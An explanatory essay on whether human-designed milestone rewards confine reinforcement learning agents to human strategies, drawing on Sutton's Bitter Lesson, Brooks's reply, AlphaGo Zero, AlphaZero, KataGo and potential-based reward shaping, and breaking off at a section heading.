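# Do human-designed milestones limit AI agents to human strategies?

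## What is a milestone reward, and why might it limit an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment (such as a board game, a simulated car, or a computer with a command line) and receives a number called the reward, which its designers set up to be high when things go well. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, now usually a neural network, and a trajectory is one complete attempt at a task. Training takes many attempts. After each batch, the learning algorithm compares each trajectory's total reward with what the agent usually gets, then adjusts the policy to make actions from the better attempts more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely. The agent can learn without being shown the right actions, but someone has to decide what earns reward.

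The simplest option is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, such as winning a game or completing a task. A milestone is an intermediate state or event that a designer has marked as progress, and a milestone reward is extra reward for reaching it, whether or not the agent goes on to complete the task. Researchers disagree about the long-term effects of milestone rewards. Some argue that they build human habits into the agent and keep it from finding better strategies. Others argue that an agent that almost never succeeds has nothing to learn from without them.

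Take an agent whose job is to fix a bug. An online shop charges the wrong tax, and the agent can read the shop's code, edit it and run it. A set of tests passes only if the charge comes out right. Under an outcome reward the agent gets 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A designer who knows how programmers work might add 0.2 for opening the file that contains the fault, and 0.3 for reproducing the fault, which means writing a short script that makes the wrong charge appear on demand. The total for one trajectory is then

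R = T + 0.2F + 0.3B

where T, F and B are each 1 if the tests passed, the agent opened the file and the agent reproduced the bug, and 0 if not. (Paying 0.7 when seven tests in ten pass would be partial credit, a grade for the finished product that leaves the route open.)

Reproducing the fault is an optional milestone because some successful trajectories skip it, as when a programmer spots a mistake by reading the code. A designer can mistake an optional milestone for an unavoidable one, which every successful trajectory must pass through. Opening the faulty file looks unavoidable, but an agent might succeed without it by repairing the file that calls the faulty one or by undoing the latest change to the whole program.

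Suppose the agent has found two ways of working. In the careful one, it opens the file, reproduces the fault and then writes a fix, and the tests pass in 60% of attempts. In the lazy one, it rolls back the latest change without investigating, and the tests pass in 80% of attempts because most faults arrived with that change. With outcome reward alone, the careful method earns 0.6 on average and the lazy one 0.8. Adding the milestones raises the careful method to 1.1 and leaves the lazy one at 0.8, so training pushes the agent towards the method that works less often. These numbers are invented, and smaller bonuses would reverse the result (at 0.05 per milestone, the careful method earns only 0.7). But milestone rewards can favour a less successful method in this way, and the case against them depends on that.

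### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument that milestones limit discovery runs as follows.

1. Designers choose milestones from what people already know about doing the task.
2. Milestone rewards shift an agent towards routes that pass through the milestones.
3. Some tasks have routes that skip the milestones and work as well as the human ones, or better.
4. With outcome reward alone, and enough computation, an agent would find some of those routes.
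5. Further training does not undo the shift that the milestones caused.

If all five claims hold for a task, an agent trained with milestones stays with human strategies where an agent trained without them would have gone further. The claim that designers draw on what people know is true almost by definition. The other four are empirical, and each can fail separately. Short versions of the argument tend to omit the fifth claim, but if a designer can withdraw the milestones halfway through training without lasting damage, the first four are little cause for concern.

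Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gives the historical evidence for this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in many fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders. Sutton concludes that building in knowledge always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and the breakthrough then comes from search and learning on a larger scale.

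The word "reward" does not occur in Sutton's essay, which is about built-in knowledge in general. His reasons for its bad record are mostly about researchers: time spent on human knowledge is time not spent on methods that scale, people become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system until it can no longer make good use of more computation. These reasons don't easily apply to the bug-fixing agent. Its two bonuses are a few lines of code that take little of a researcher's time, and the agent can train on ten times as many computers with or without them. If milestones do harm, they do it by changing what the agent is rewarded for, which is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence.

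The textbook that Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto discusses reward more directly. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, never for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might find a way to take pieces at the cost of losing the game. In their view, the reward should express what the designer wants done, and knowledge of how to do it belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy.

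This is good evidence that milestone rewards change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they push agents towards human strategies. A program that captures pieces but loses the game is playing in a way no human teacher would recommend. Sutton and Barto also don't reject intermediate rewards outright. They recommend a technique borrowed from animal training, in which the designer starts with a reward the beginner can earn and moves step by step towards the real one. Their advice implies that the problem is leaving the wrong reward in place.

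The strongest statement of such a limit is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs. They argue that relying on "human prejudgement" usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the human rater fails to appreciate. Instead of having an expert score what the agent proposes before anyone has seen the consequences, they want "grounded" rewards, which arise from the environment. A person can give a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, but not by marking the recipe.

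A milestone reward partly fits both descriptions. Whether the script reproduced the fault is a fact about the environment, and Silver and Sutton would allow "the occurrence of specific events" as a signal. But a person decided before the first attempt that this event was worth 0.3. The reward also limits the agent less strictly than the ceiling they describe. A rater who dislikes an unfamiliar method can mark it down every time, so the agent never gains by using it. In the bug-fixing scheme, an unfamiliar method that works still earns the full reward of 1, although the familiar method earns more. How much that matters depends on the size of the bonuses and the difference between the two methods' success rates.

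Silver and Sutton also accept intermediate goals, but they object to people fixing the steps in advance. The ideas they want to revive from earlier reinforcement learning include methods that let an agent break a complex task into manageable sub-goals.

### What Sutton has said since

In an August 2025 talk, Sutton described a design for such an agent, which he calls OaK. According to the abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually and the system keeps creating its own abstractions "in state and time". An abstraction in time is a stretch of behaviour that the agent can treat as one unit, like "reproduce the fault". An OaK agent would therefore have something much like milestones, but it would have found them itself and could drop them.

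Both men have since founded companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to launch Ineffable Intelligence, and listed it among new laboratories trying to build systems that learn continuously. Sutton and another former student, Khurram Javed, left John Carmack's Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* connects the new company with Sutton's argument in June that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. He wants agents that handle variation, evaluation and selection on their own. A milestone conflicts with that goal because somebody else has done part of the evaluation for the agent.

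Yet in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton is milder than his reputation. He says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it should work together with learning. In practice, he says, the two "have been enemies" because people who were fond of existing knowledge wanted it to win. The 2019 essay makes the same concession near the start, though its admirers often miss it. Asked about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, he says that he felt vindicated, but also that it could have gone either way. He considers large language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they turned enormous amounts of computation into ability by training on text from the internet, but then the finite stock of human text began to limit them.

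Sutton says in the interview that nobody can say what the right abstractions are, because they depend on the agent's world, and the agent will have to learn them there. If so, presumably nobody can name the right milestones either. That inference is fair for an agent in an open-ended world, which is the kind Oak Lab wants to build. It is less compelling for an agent fixing a tax bug in a web shop, because a competent programmer can say in advance a good deal about what any repair will involve.

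### Does human design vanish or only move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that the human contribution never went away. People designed the front end of successful image-labelling networks to handle objects appearing anywhere in the picture. These networks lack colour constancy, the human ability to see a colour as the same under different light, and he blames this for one network mistaking a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A far larger training set might fix the problem, but people would have to assemble and label the images, which Brooks calls "sleight of hand". People also choose the network's architecture and training regime. He wants everything a solution requires to be counted, including human ingenuity and electricity.

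This holds up well as a description. Even without the two bonuses, people have still chosen the shop's code, selected the bug, written the tests, built the isolated computer on which the bug-fixing agent works, and designed the network. Silver and Sutton's main example also relies on human work. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more through its own attempts. In the Sequoia interview, Javed counts the human work behind a system, as Brooks does. When the interviewer cites self-driving cars trained in simulation as a success for synthetic data, Javed asks how many engineers it took to build the simulator. Brooks concludes from such counts that human design will remain, while Javed concludes that it is a bottleneck to remove.

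Brooks's reply doesn't answer the argument about milestones, because it counts how much human work goes into a system, while the argument concerns what that work rules out. He says that encoding knowledge in labels is "just as much" building it in as designing a colour stage would be. That may be true if the measure is effort. But someone can spend a hundred hours writing thorough tests and still leave the agent free to pass them in any way, while a bonus for reproducing the fault takes five minutes to add and limits that freedom. The total amount of human work also doesn't have to stay constant when it moves from one part of a system to another. AlphaProof, for example, produced a thousand proofs for every one that people had given it.

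Sutton ends his essay by listing symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, but a few paragraphs earlier he praises modern vision networks for using only convolution "and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is itself a built-in symmetry, so the network treats a cat in the corner of a picture the same way as a cat in the middle. It has done no visible harm, presumably because it excludes hardly any answer that anyone would want. The first reader to comment under Brooks's post stated the condition better than Brooks or Sutton had, writing that the trick is to encode knowledge that constrains incorrect solutions and leaves the correct ones alone. He added that it is not at all obvious how to do this. A truly unavoidable milestone comes close to meeting that condition, but an optional one fails it because rewarding it also constrains correct solutions that skip it.

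If Brooks is right that design removed from one place moves to another, then people who train agents without milestones should be guiding them by some other means, and that guidance may carry human habits of its own. There are four main places to look for this guidance.

| Where human knowledge enters | In the bug-fixing task | How it could hold the agent to human strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Repairs by programmers, which the agent learns to imitate before trial and error begins | Unfamiliar actions start out so improbable that the agent hardly ever tries them |
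| Input features | A hand-made summary of the code in place of the raw files | The agent cannot act on anything the summary omits |
| Rewards | Bonuses for opening the file and reproducing the fault | Unfamiliar routes earn less than familiar ones |
| Choice of tasks | Which bugs the agent practises on, and in what order | The agent never meets a bug for which the unfamiliar route is the better one |

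These four differ in how long their influence lasts. Demonstrations set a starting point, which later reward can override as long as the agent still tries other actions occasionally. This is why Sutton and Barto prefer to put a designer's guesses into the initial policy rather than the reward, since later learning can correct a wrong guess in the policy. Information left out of a feature stays missing from it, and a milestone reward influences the agent for as long as the designer keeps giving it.

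People also confuse these sources of human influence and treat evidence about one as evidence about another. AlphaGo Zero, often cited in this debate, learned Go without human games or hand-made features, but whether its success is also evidence about rewards is a separate question. With language models, people can make the opposite mistake of crediting a milestone with strategies that came from the training data. An agent rewarded only for passing tests may still repair code exactly as people do because the model it started from was trained on so much human writing about repairing code, so human strategies in the finished agent do not show that a milestone put them there.

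### Two meanings of "cap"

The claim that milestones cap an agent can mean two things. A cap on performance limits how well the agent can ever do, however long it trains. A cap on strategy limits which ways of succeeding it finds or keeps, whatever its score. An agent can have a cap on strategy without a cap on performance, and detecting each requires different observations.

To test whether milestones cap performance, one would train two agents from the same starting point, on the same tasks and with the same algorithm, giving milestone rewards to only one, and score both on the final outcome alone. If Sutton's pattern holds, the agent with milestones will lead early and level off, and the other will overtake it. A gap at the end of a fixed training budget is much weaker evidence, since the agent that is behind may still be improving. It also matters how long this takes. Sutton's case depends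 on computation getting steadily cheaper, but Brooks doubted in 2019 that this would continue, citing computer architects who put the doubling time for a single chip at twenty years, up from one. If the agent without milestones pulls ahead only after more training than anyone can afford, the cap exists but has no practical effect.

The outcome-only agent has to succeed at least occasionally. If all its attempts fail, they all score zero, and its flat results can't show how milestones affect an agent that can learn. A plateau in the milestone-trained agent's score is also hard to interpret, because it could have several causes. One way to investigate is to stop rewarding milestones once the agent has levelled off. If the score then rises, the milestone reward had been limiting it. If the score doesn't change, there may be no better route to find, or the agent may have stopped trying alternatives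 so long ago that it no longer comes across them.

A cap on strategy will not show up in scores. If both ways of fixing the tax bug now pass the tests 80% of the time, outcome reward alone favours neither. With the original bonuses, the careful route earns 1.3 and the rollback 0.8, so the agent learns to be careful and stops using the rollback. Its success rate stays the same. To notice the loss, somebody has to read the successful trajectories, sort them by route and count how many skip the milestone. A route that outcome-only agents keep using and milestone agents abandon, although it works equally well for both, would be evidence of a cap. The outcome-only agents are needed as a control group because an agent with no milestones can also settle on one method and drop the rest. The loss may matter later even if it does no harm now, since a route that is only as good as the other on easy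 bugs could be better on hard ones.

An agent that behaves surprisingly may still be limited by its milestones. A designer who rewards reproducing the fault has not specified how to do it, so the agent may find a way that no programmer has thought of. That would count against the broad claim that milestones limit agents to human strategies, but the agent might still have given up every strategy that doesn't involve reproducing the fault.

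## Did AlphaGo Zero win because it had no human milestones?

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and then won 100 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Neither program had human milestones, since both earned reward only for winning. The result is therefore evidence about other kinds of human knowledge and applies to milestones only by analogy.

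### How AlphaGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the first AlphaGo in stages. They first trained a neural network to predict the human player's next move in about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen before. A much cruder model, also trained on human games, was right only 24% of the time but took two microseconds per move, compared with the network's three milliseconds.

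In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a copy of the imitation network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. The only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game, so AlphaGo received no reward for capturing stones, securing a corner or reaching any other position that a teacher would call progress. This stage took one day, compared with three weeks for the imitation, and produced a policy that beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. The team then used self-play games to train a value network to estimate from a position which side would win.

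During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by trying out many continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. At each point in the search it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the continuations tried so far, P(a) is the probability that a policy network gives the move before the search tries it, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The search rarely tries a move with a very small P unless the first few trials go well. To judge the position at the end of a line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game that the crude model played to the finish.

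The advance probabilities came from the imitation network. Silver and colleagues also tried taking them from the stronger, reward-trained policy, but AlphaGo played worse. They suggest this is because people pick a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Human habits therefore directly influenced which moves AlphaGo considered, and the reward-trained policy contributed only through the value network. Here outcome reward narrowed the agent's choices, although one might expect it to widen them and human guidance to narrow them.

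### What AlphaGo Zero did without

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed three things from this design.

- **Human games.** Zero started with random weights and random moves.
- **Handcrafted features.** AlphaGo's network received 48 grids of information about each position. Some of them marked how many stones a move would capture, or whether it would succeed in a ladder, a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Zero received only the stones on the board, their positions over the preceding turns, and whose turn it was.
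- **Rollouts.** Zero judged positions with its network alone.

AlphaGo Zero also dropped a rule, used by all earlier programs, against filling in a player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. The rule is nearly always good advice, but it removes legal moves from consideration, which limits a player more strictly than any bonus would.

Training then ran in a loop. A single network took a position and produced two outputs, a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who would win. The program played games against itself, and before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of the tree search, guided by the network. The number of times the search had visited each move gave a new set of probabilities, π, which were usually much better than the network's own. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner, recorded as z = +1 or −1 from each player's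 point of view. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the winner poorly, the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. If the adjusted network won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network, it replaced that network in generating games.

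The second term matters for the argument about milestones because the search supplied a target for every move, while Zero's reward arrived only once per game. No person wrote this extensive intermediate guidance. The program could produce it because it knew the rules exactly and could simulate any continuation. In Rodney Brooks's terms, some of the human design had moved elsewhere. Silver and colleagues list what remained: the rules, the scoring method, a network shaped to fit the grid, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. None of these favours one style of play over another. But an agent that repairs software or handles customers has no exact simulator of its world, so it cannot replace human guidance in quite this way.

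### How much came from dropping human knowledge?

Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72. In that match, Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and AlphaGo Lee on 48. The result reflects every difference between the two programs, including Zero's better type of network and new learning algorithm. A third program, AlphaGo Master, helps separate the effects of these differences. It had Zero's network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm, but kept the human games, handcrafted features and rollouts. In January 2017 it won all 60 online games it played against the strongest professionals.

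| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win or loss |
| Start of training | Human games | Human games | Random play |
| Handcrafted features and rollouts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network | Two separate convolutional networks | One combined residual network | One combined residual network |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four. Zero is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Master, which still relied on human data, had already gained 1,119 of those points, or 77%. That leaves 327 points for all the differences between Zero and Master. The usual Elo formula predicts about 87 wins in 100 for a gap of that size, and Zero won their match 89 to 11.

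A separate experiment suggests that much of Master's gain over AlphaGo Lee came from its network design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games and varied only the design. Using a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these gains are close to the 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and Master, but the match may be partly luck, since the test networks all learned from Zero's games and used Zero's search. Still, each design change added more points in that test than the whole gap between Master and Zero.

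Even the 327 points don't cleanly measure how much human knowledge hurt performance. The Zero that played Master came from a second, longer run, which lasted 40 days and used a network with twice as many blocks as the run that produced the 100–0 result. Master also differed from Zero in three respects, and their effects can't be separated using the match results. Either the human games or the rollouts may have held Master back. Rollouts clearly helped in 2016, when AlphaGo with both rollouts and a value network won at least 95% of its games against versions that had only one of the two. By 2017 a program with a better network could do without them. This fits Richard Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps at first and loses its value later, but it shows only that the rollouts became unnecessary, not that they did any harm.

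If starting from human games limited Master's performance, the limit was far above human level. Master shows that an agent can begin by imitating people and still learn to beat all of them if it is then trained with reinforcement learning. Master is also the more relevant case for language models, since even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, named for the same idea as AlphaGo Zero, began as a model trained on human text.

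Milestones might restrict an agent to human strategies more than human games restricted Master, because they influence the agent throughout training rather than only at the start. But two or three bonuses contain much less information about how to play than 30 million human moves do, so milestones could also restrict it less.

### Did Zero find strategies that people had missed?

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as Zero's, to predict the moves in human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for Zero, yet Zero was beating it within the first day of training. Zero also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 in the paper's table, though a sentence in the main text states the opposite. Apparently Zero could evaluate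 human games well but would often have chosen different moves.

This comparison is between a network trained only to imitate humans and one trained by reinforcement learning. The human-trained network wasn't trained further through play, so its defeat doesn't show that human examples limit an agent that goes on learning. Stronger play also doesn't necessarily mean less human play. A later, stronger version of Zero, with a larger network and 40 days of training, chose the professional's move 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the weaker version did.

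The order in which Zero learned is more revealing, because it arrived at human knowledge before going past it. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. Nobody had rewarded it for captures, and it dropped the habit because capturing stones often failed to win the game. Over the next two days it discovered many of the joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study. At one stage it favoured a sequence common in professional play, but it later preferred a variation that was previously unknown.

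AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. A teacher choosing milestones for a Go program would very likely have put ladders near the start. Zero became superhuman after learning in a different order, which suggests that people's sense of what comes first may be a poor guide for an agent that learns differently. We can't tell from this whether a bonus for reading ladders would have slowed Zero down or prevented any of its later discoveries.

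The absence of human data does not explain all unusual play. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of a game against Lee Sedol, surprised both the commentators and Lee, even though the program had learned from human games and used handcrafted features. Search and self-play had evidently taken it beyond the human examples.

### From Go to chess

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to three games. They removed one more piece of built-in knowledge, the symmetry of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had used to turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against the AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, winning 155, losing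 6 and drawing the rest.

AlphaZero's chess match with Stockfish is more relevant to the question of milestones than any result in Go. That version of Stockfish scored positions with a function that strong human players and programmers had built from handcrafted features and carefully tuned weights. Such a function gives credit for intermediate states that people regard as progress, and AlphaZero had no handcrafted function of this kind. In several games AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage, which Silver and colleagues take as a sign that it judged positions more flexibly than rule-based programs could. But Stockfish used its scores to choose moves during a search and did not learn from them as rewards. The two programs also used different search methods and ran on different hardware. The match shows that a program without human judgements of progress can beat one that uses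 them, but it does not show how those judgements would have affected AlphaZero's training.

AlphaZero also rediscovered common human chess openings and played them frequently in training. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it often used one of the two most popular human openings and rarely the other. An agent trained without human examples or milestones may still settle on human strategies because they work.

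In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people do not. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and searched for directions that separate the line of play AlphaZero chose from alternatives. For each concept, they looked for the sparsest such direction, to minimize irrelevant information. They then kept only concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that another program could learn and use.

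Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles. Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four came closer to AlphaZero's choices the second time. In one example, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They conjecture that people learn to expect certain concepts in certain positions, while AlphaZero formed its own associations.

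This is the best evidence here that an agent without human guidance found good strategies that experts had overlooked. However, the study had only four players and measured success by their agreement with AlphaZero. It also compared AlphaZero with people, whereas a test of milestones would need to compare it with a second AlphaZero trained with milestones. The result supports the third premise of the argument against milestones, that some tasks can be done successfully in ways people don't usually try. We still don't know whether a milestone reward would have kept AlphaZero from finding those ways.

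### What happened when KataGo put Go knowledge back

Putting some human knowledge back into a program like AlphaGo Zero helped it learn, but it should have done harm if removing that knowledge was what made Zero strong. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that is given some knowledge of Go but learns much as AlphaZero does, starting from random play without human games. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Most of the saving came from general improvements, but part came from the knowledge of Go.

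One addition was to train KataGo's network to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board, as well as the winner. Suppose KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't show which part of the position it got wrong. With an ownership target, the error appears in that corner, and training corrects the judgement there. In shorter runs, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without the ownership and score targets. It needed about 1.55 times as much without its Go-specific input features, including ladders, and two small shortcuts for ending games.

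An ownership target, like a milestone, gives a learner more than one bit of information per game. But KataGo only has to predict who will own a corner. It earns no reward for owning it, so it can give the corner away if that wins the game. The target also doesn't depend on any opinion about how to play well, because it follows from the rules, which make the final score a sum over the points of the board. It is a good example of knowledge that speeds learning without penalising any successful strategy. Wu suggests more generally that when an outcome is made up of separate sub-events, predicting them is likely to help.

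KataGo does have one designed reward besides winning. It receives a small bonus for a larger margin of victory, which is a form of partial credit. If x is the final margin, x₀ the margin the network expected at the start of the search and b the width of the board, the total reward early in training was

sign(x) + 0.5 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The second term always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so even the narrowest win is worth more than the narrowest loss. It can still affect which risks KataGo takes. On a full-size board, finishing 19 points better than expected adds 0.25, the same as raising the chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points. Wu included the bonus to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play, and did not measure its effect on strength separately.

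KataGo's designers also influence what it practises. About 5% of its training games give one side extra moves, and another 5% begin with unusual openings. Wu wanted the program to handle positions that strong players would never reach, so that amateurs could use it to study their own games. He expected little effect on its overall strength.

KataGo kept improving with these additions. Its original run used about 27 graphics processors for 19 days, or 513 processor-days. By 2022 its latest networks had received more than 15,000 processor-days of training and were stronger still. Under Sutton's pattern, a program with built-in knowledge eventually levels off, but KataGo had not obviously done so after a thirtyfold increase in computation. There is no comparable run without the additions, so we don't know whether KataGo would have ended up stronger without them.

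### Strategies that self-play missed

Learning from its own games limits a program even without human habits, because the program gets good at the positions its own play leads to. An opponent who plays very differently may lead it into positions it has never seen. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack of this sort on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers used KataGo's own architecture and training improvements to train a program specifically to beat it, and they succeeded.

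So KataGo's millions of games against itself had not prepared it for some strategies that could beat it. KataGo was also trained with extra targets and a score bonus, but these don't obviously explain the weakness. Schut and colleagues also cite work suggesting that AlphaZero, which had neither, may be vulnerable to adversarial changes. An agent can miss strategies because of the opponents it practised against, and removing all human guidance would not fix that. The argument against milestones assumes that an agent trained only on outcome reward would find some of the routes that people miss. These programs did find some, but they missed others.

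### Why winning is reward enough in Go

Outcome reward works unusually well in Go because one side always wins when a program plays against itself. The second player usually receives 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second, and the half point rules out a tie. Even the first game between two random players produces a winner and a loser, so the learning algorithm can start to compare their moves.

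The balance persists as the program improves, because its opponent improves with it. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the success rate is p, the variance of the reward, which measures how much attempts differ, is p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and self-play keeps p roughly there. For an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the variance is about 0.001, which is 250 times smaller, and for one that always fails it is zero. If AlphaGo Zero had spent its first days playing only against Lee Sedol, it would have lost every game and learned almost nothing from the results.

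Winning is also exactly what the designers want from a Go program. A move that wins by half a point with 90% probability is better than one that wins by thirty points with 60% probability, and a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss ranks them correctly. This reward is slightly less convenient in chess because many games are drawn, but AlphaZero evidently played enough decisive games to learn.

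The bug-fixing agent has no opponent that starts out as weak as it is, and the tax bug is equally hard on every attempt.

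## When does an intermediate reward change which strategy an agent learns?

An agent without a well-matched opponent needs another source of early feedback, so designers often reward it for intermediate progress. Some of these rewards only speed up learning, but others change which strategy gets the most reward, so that even an agent that learns perfectly ends up with the wrong one.

### How large a bonus is too large?

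An agent has to walk through a building to the exit. The route people use takes 10 steps and passes two milestones, at steps 3 and 6. A shortcut through a door that nobody uses takes 5 steps and passes neither. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1. Like many reinforcement learning agents, this one discounts later rewards: each step multiplies a reward by a factor γ, here 0.9, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one. With outcome reward alone, the two routes are worth

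human route: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349

shortcut: 0.9⁵ = 0.590

and the shortcut wins. Now let each milestone pay a bonus b. The shortcut is still worth 0.590, but the human route is worth

0.9¹⁰ + b(0.9³ + 0.9⁶) = 0.349 + 1.260b

which exceeds 0.590 once b is above about 0.19.

At a bonus of 0.1, the human route is worth 0.475, and the shortcut remains the optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected reward. At 0.2, the human route is worth 0.601 and becomes optimal. With a bonus that large, more training can't move the agent to the shortcut, because the better it learns, the more reliably it takes the longer human route.

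The threshold depends heavily on the discount. With γ = 0.99, delay reduces the reward only slightly. The shortcut is worth 0.951 and the human route 0.904, so a bonus of 0.025 is enough to make the human route better. With no discount, both routes earn the full reward of 1, and any bonus makes the human route better. A bonus that is tiny compared with the final reward can therefore still change which strategy the agent learns. To avoid this, the bonus has to be small compared with the shortcut's advantage, and the designer usually doesn't know how large that advantage is.

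### Shaping that leaves the best route alone

There is a kind of extra reward that never changes the optimal policy, whatever the environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, have the designer give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

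on top of the outcome reward. This is potential-based shaping.

In the building, let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.3 after the first milestone, 0.6 after the second, and 0 at the exit. On the human route, the agent gains 0.27 at step 3 and loses 0.03 on each of the next two steps. It then gains 0.24 at step 6, loses 0.06 on each of the next three steps, and loses 0.6 when it reaches the exit. The discounted sum of these amounts is exactly zero, so the human route is still worth 0.349, compared with 0.590 for the shortcut.

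The same thing happens with any potential. If a route passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to sₙ, its discounted shaping rewards are

γ[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ²[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The agent earns γ²Φ(s₁) when it arrives at s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves, and likewise for every later state before the last. The sum telescopes to

γⁿ⁺¹Φ(sₙ) − γΦ(s₀)

With a potential of zero at the exit, only −γΦ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it lowers the return of both routes equally, and the shortcut still has the higher return. If the agent kept its potential at the exit, the human route would end with extra reward, and a final potential above about 0.77 would make the human route the best one again.

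The theorem also holds in environments with randomness. Klassen (2016) gives the proof in lecture slides on the paper. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. By the same argument, nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any extra reward of another form makes a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. The plain bonus of 0.1 was of another form and did no harm, but a designer could have been sure of that only by knowing the length of the shortcut, and a designer who knew that would have little need for milestones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies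 of a given task.

A designer can also build milestones into the potential. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags already collected and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps needed. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t, and the 0.5 assumes that the agent is on average halfway to the next one. Ng and colleagues found that potentials of this kind could substantially shorten learning.

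### What the theorem leaves open

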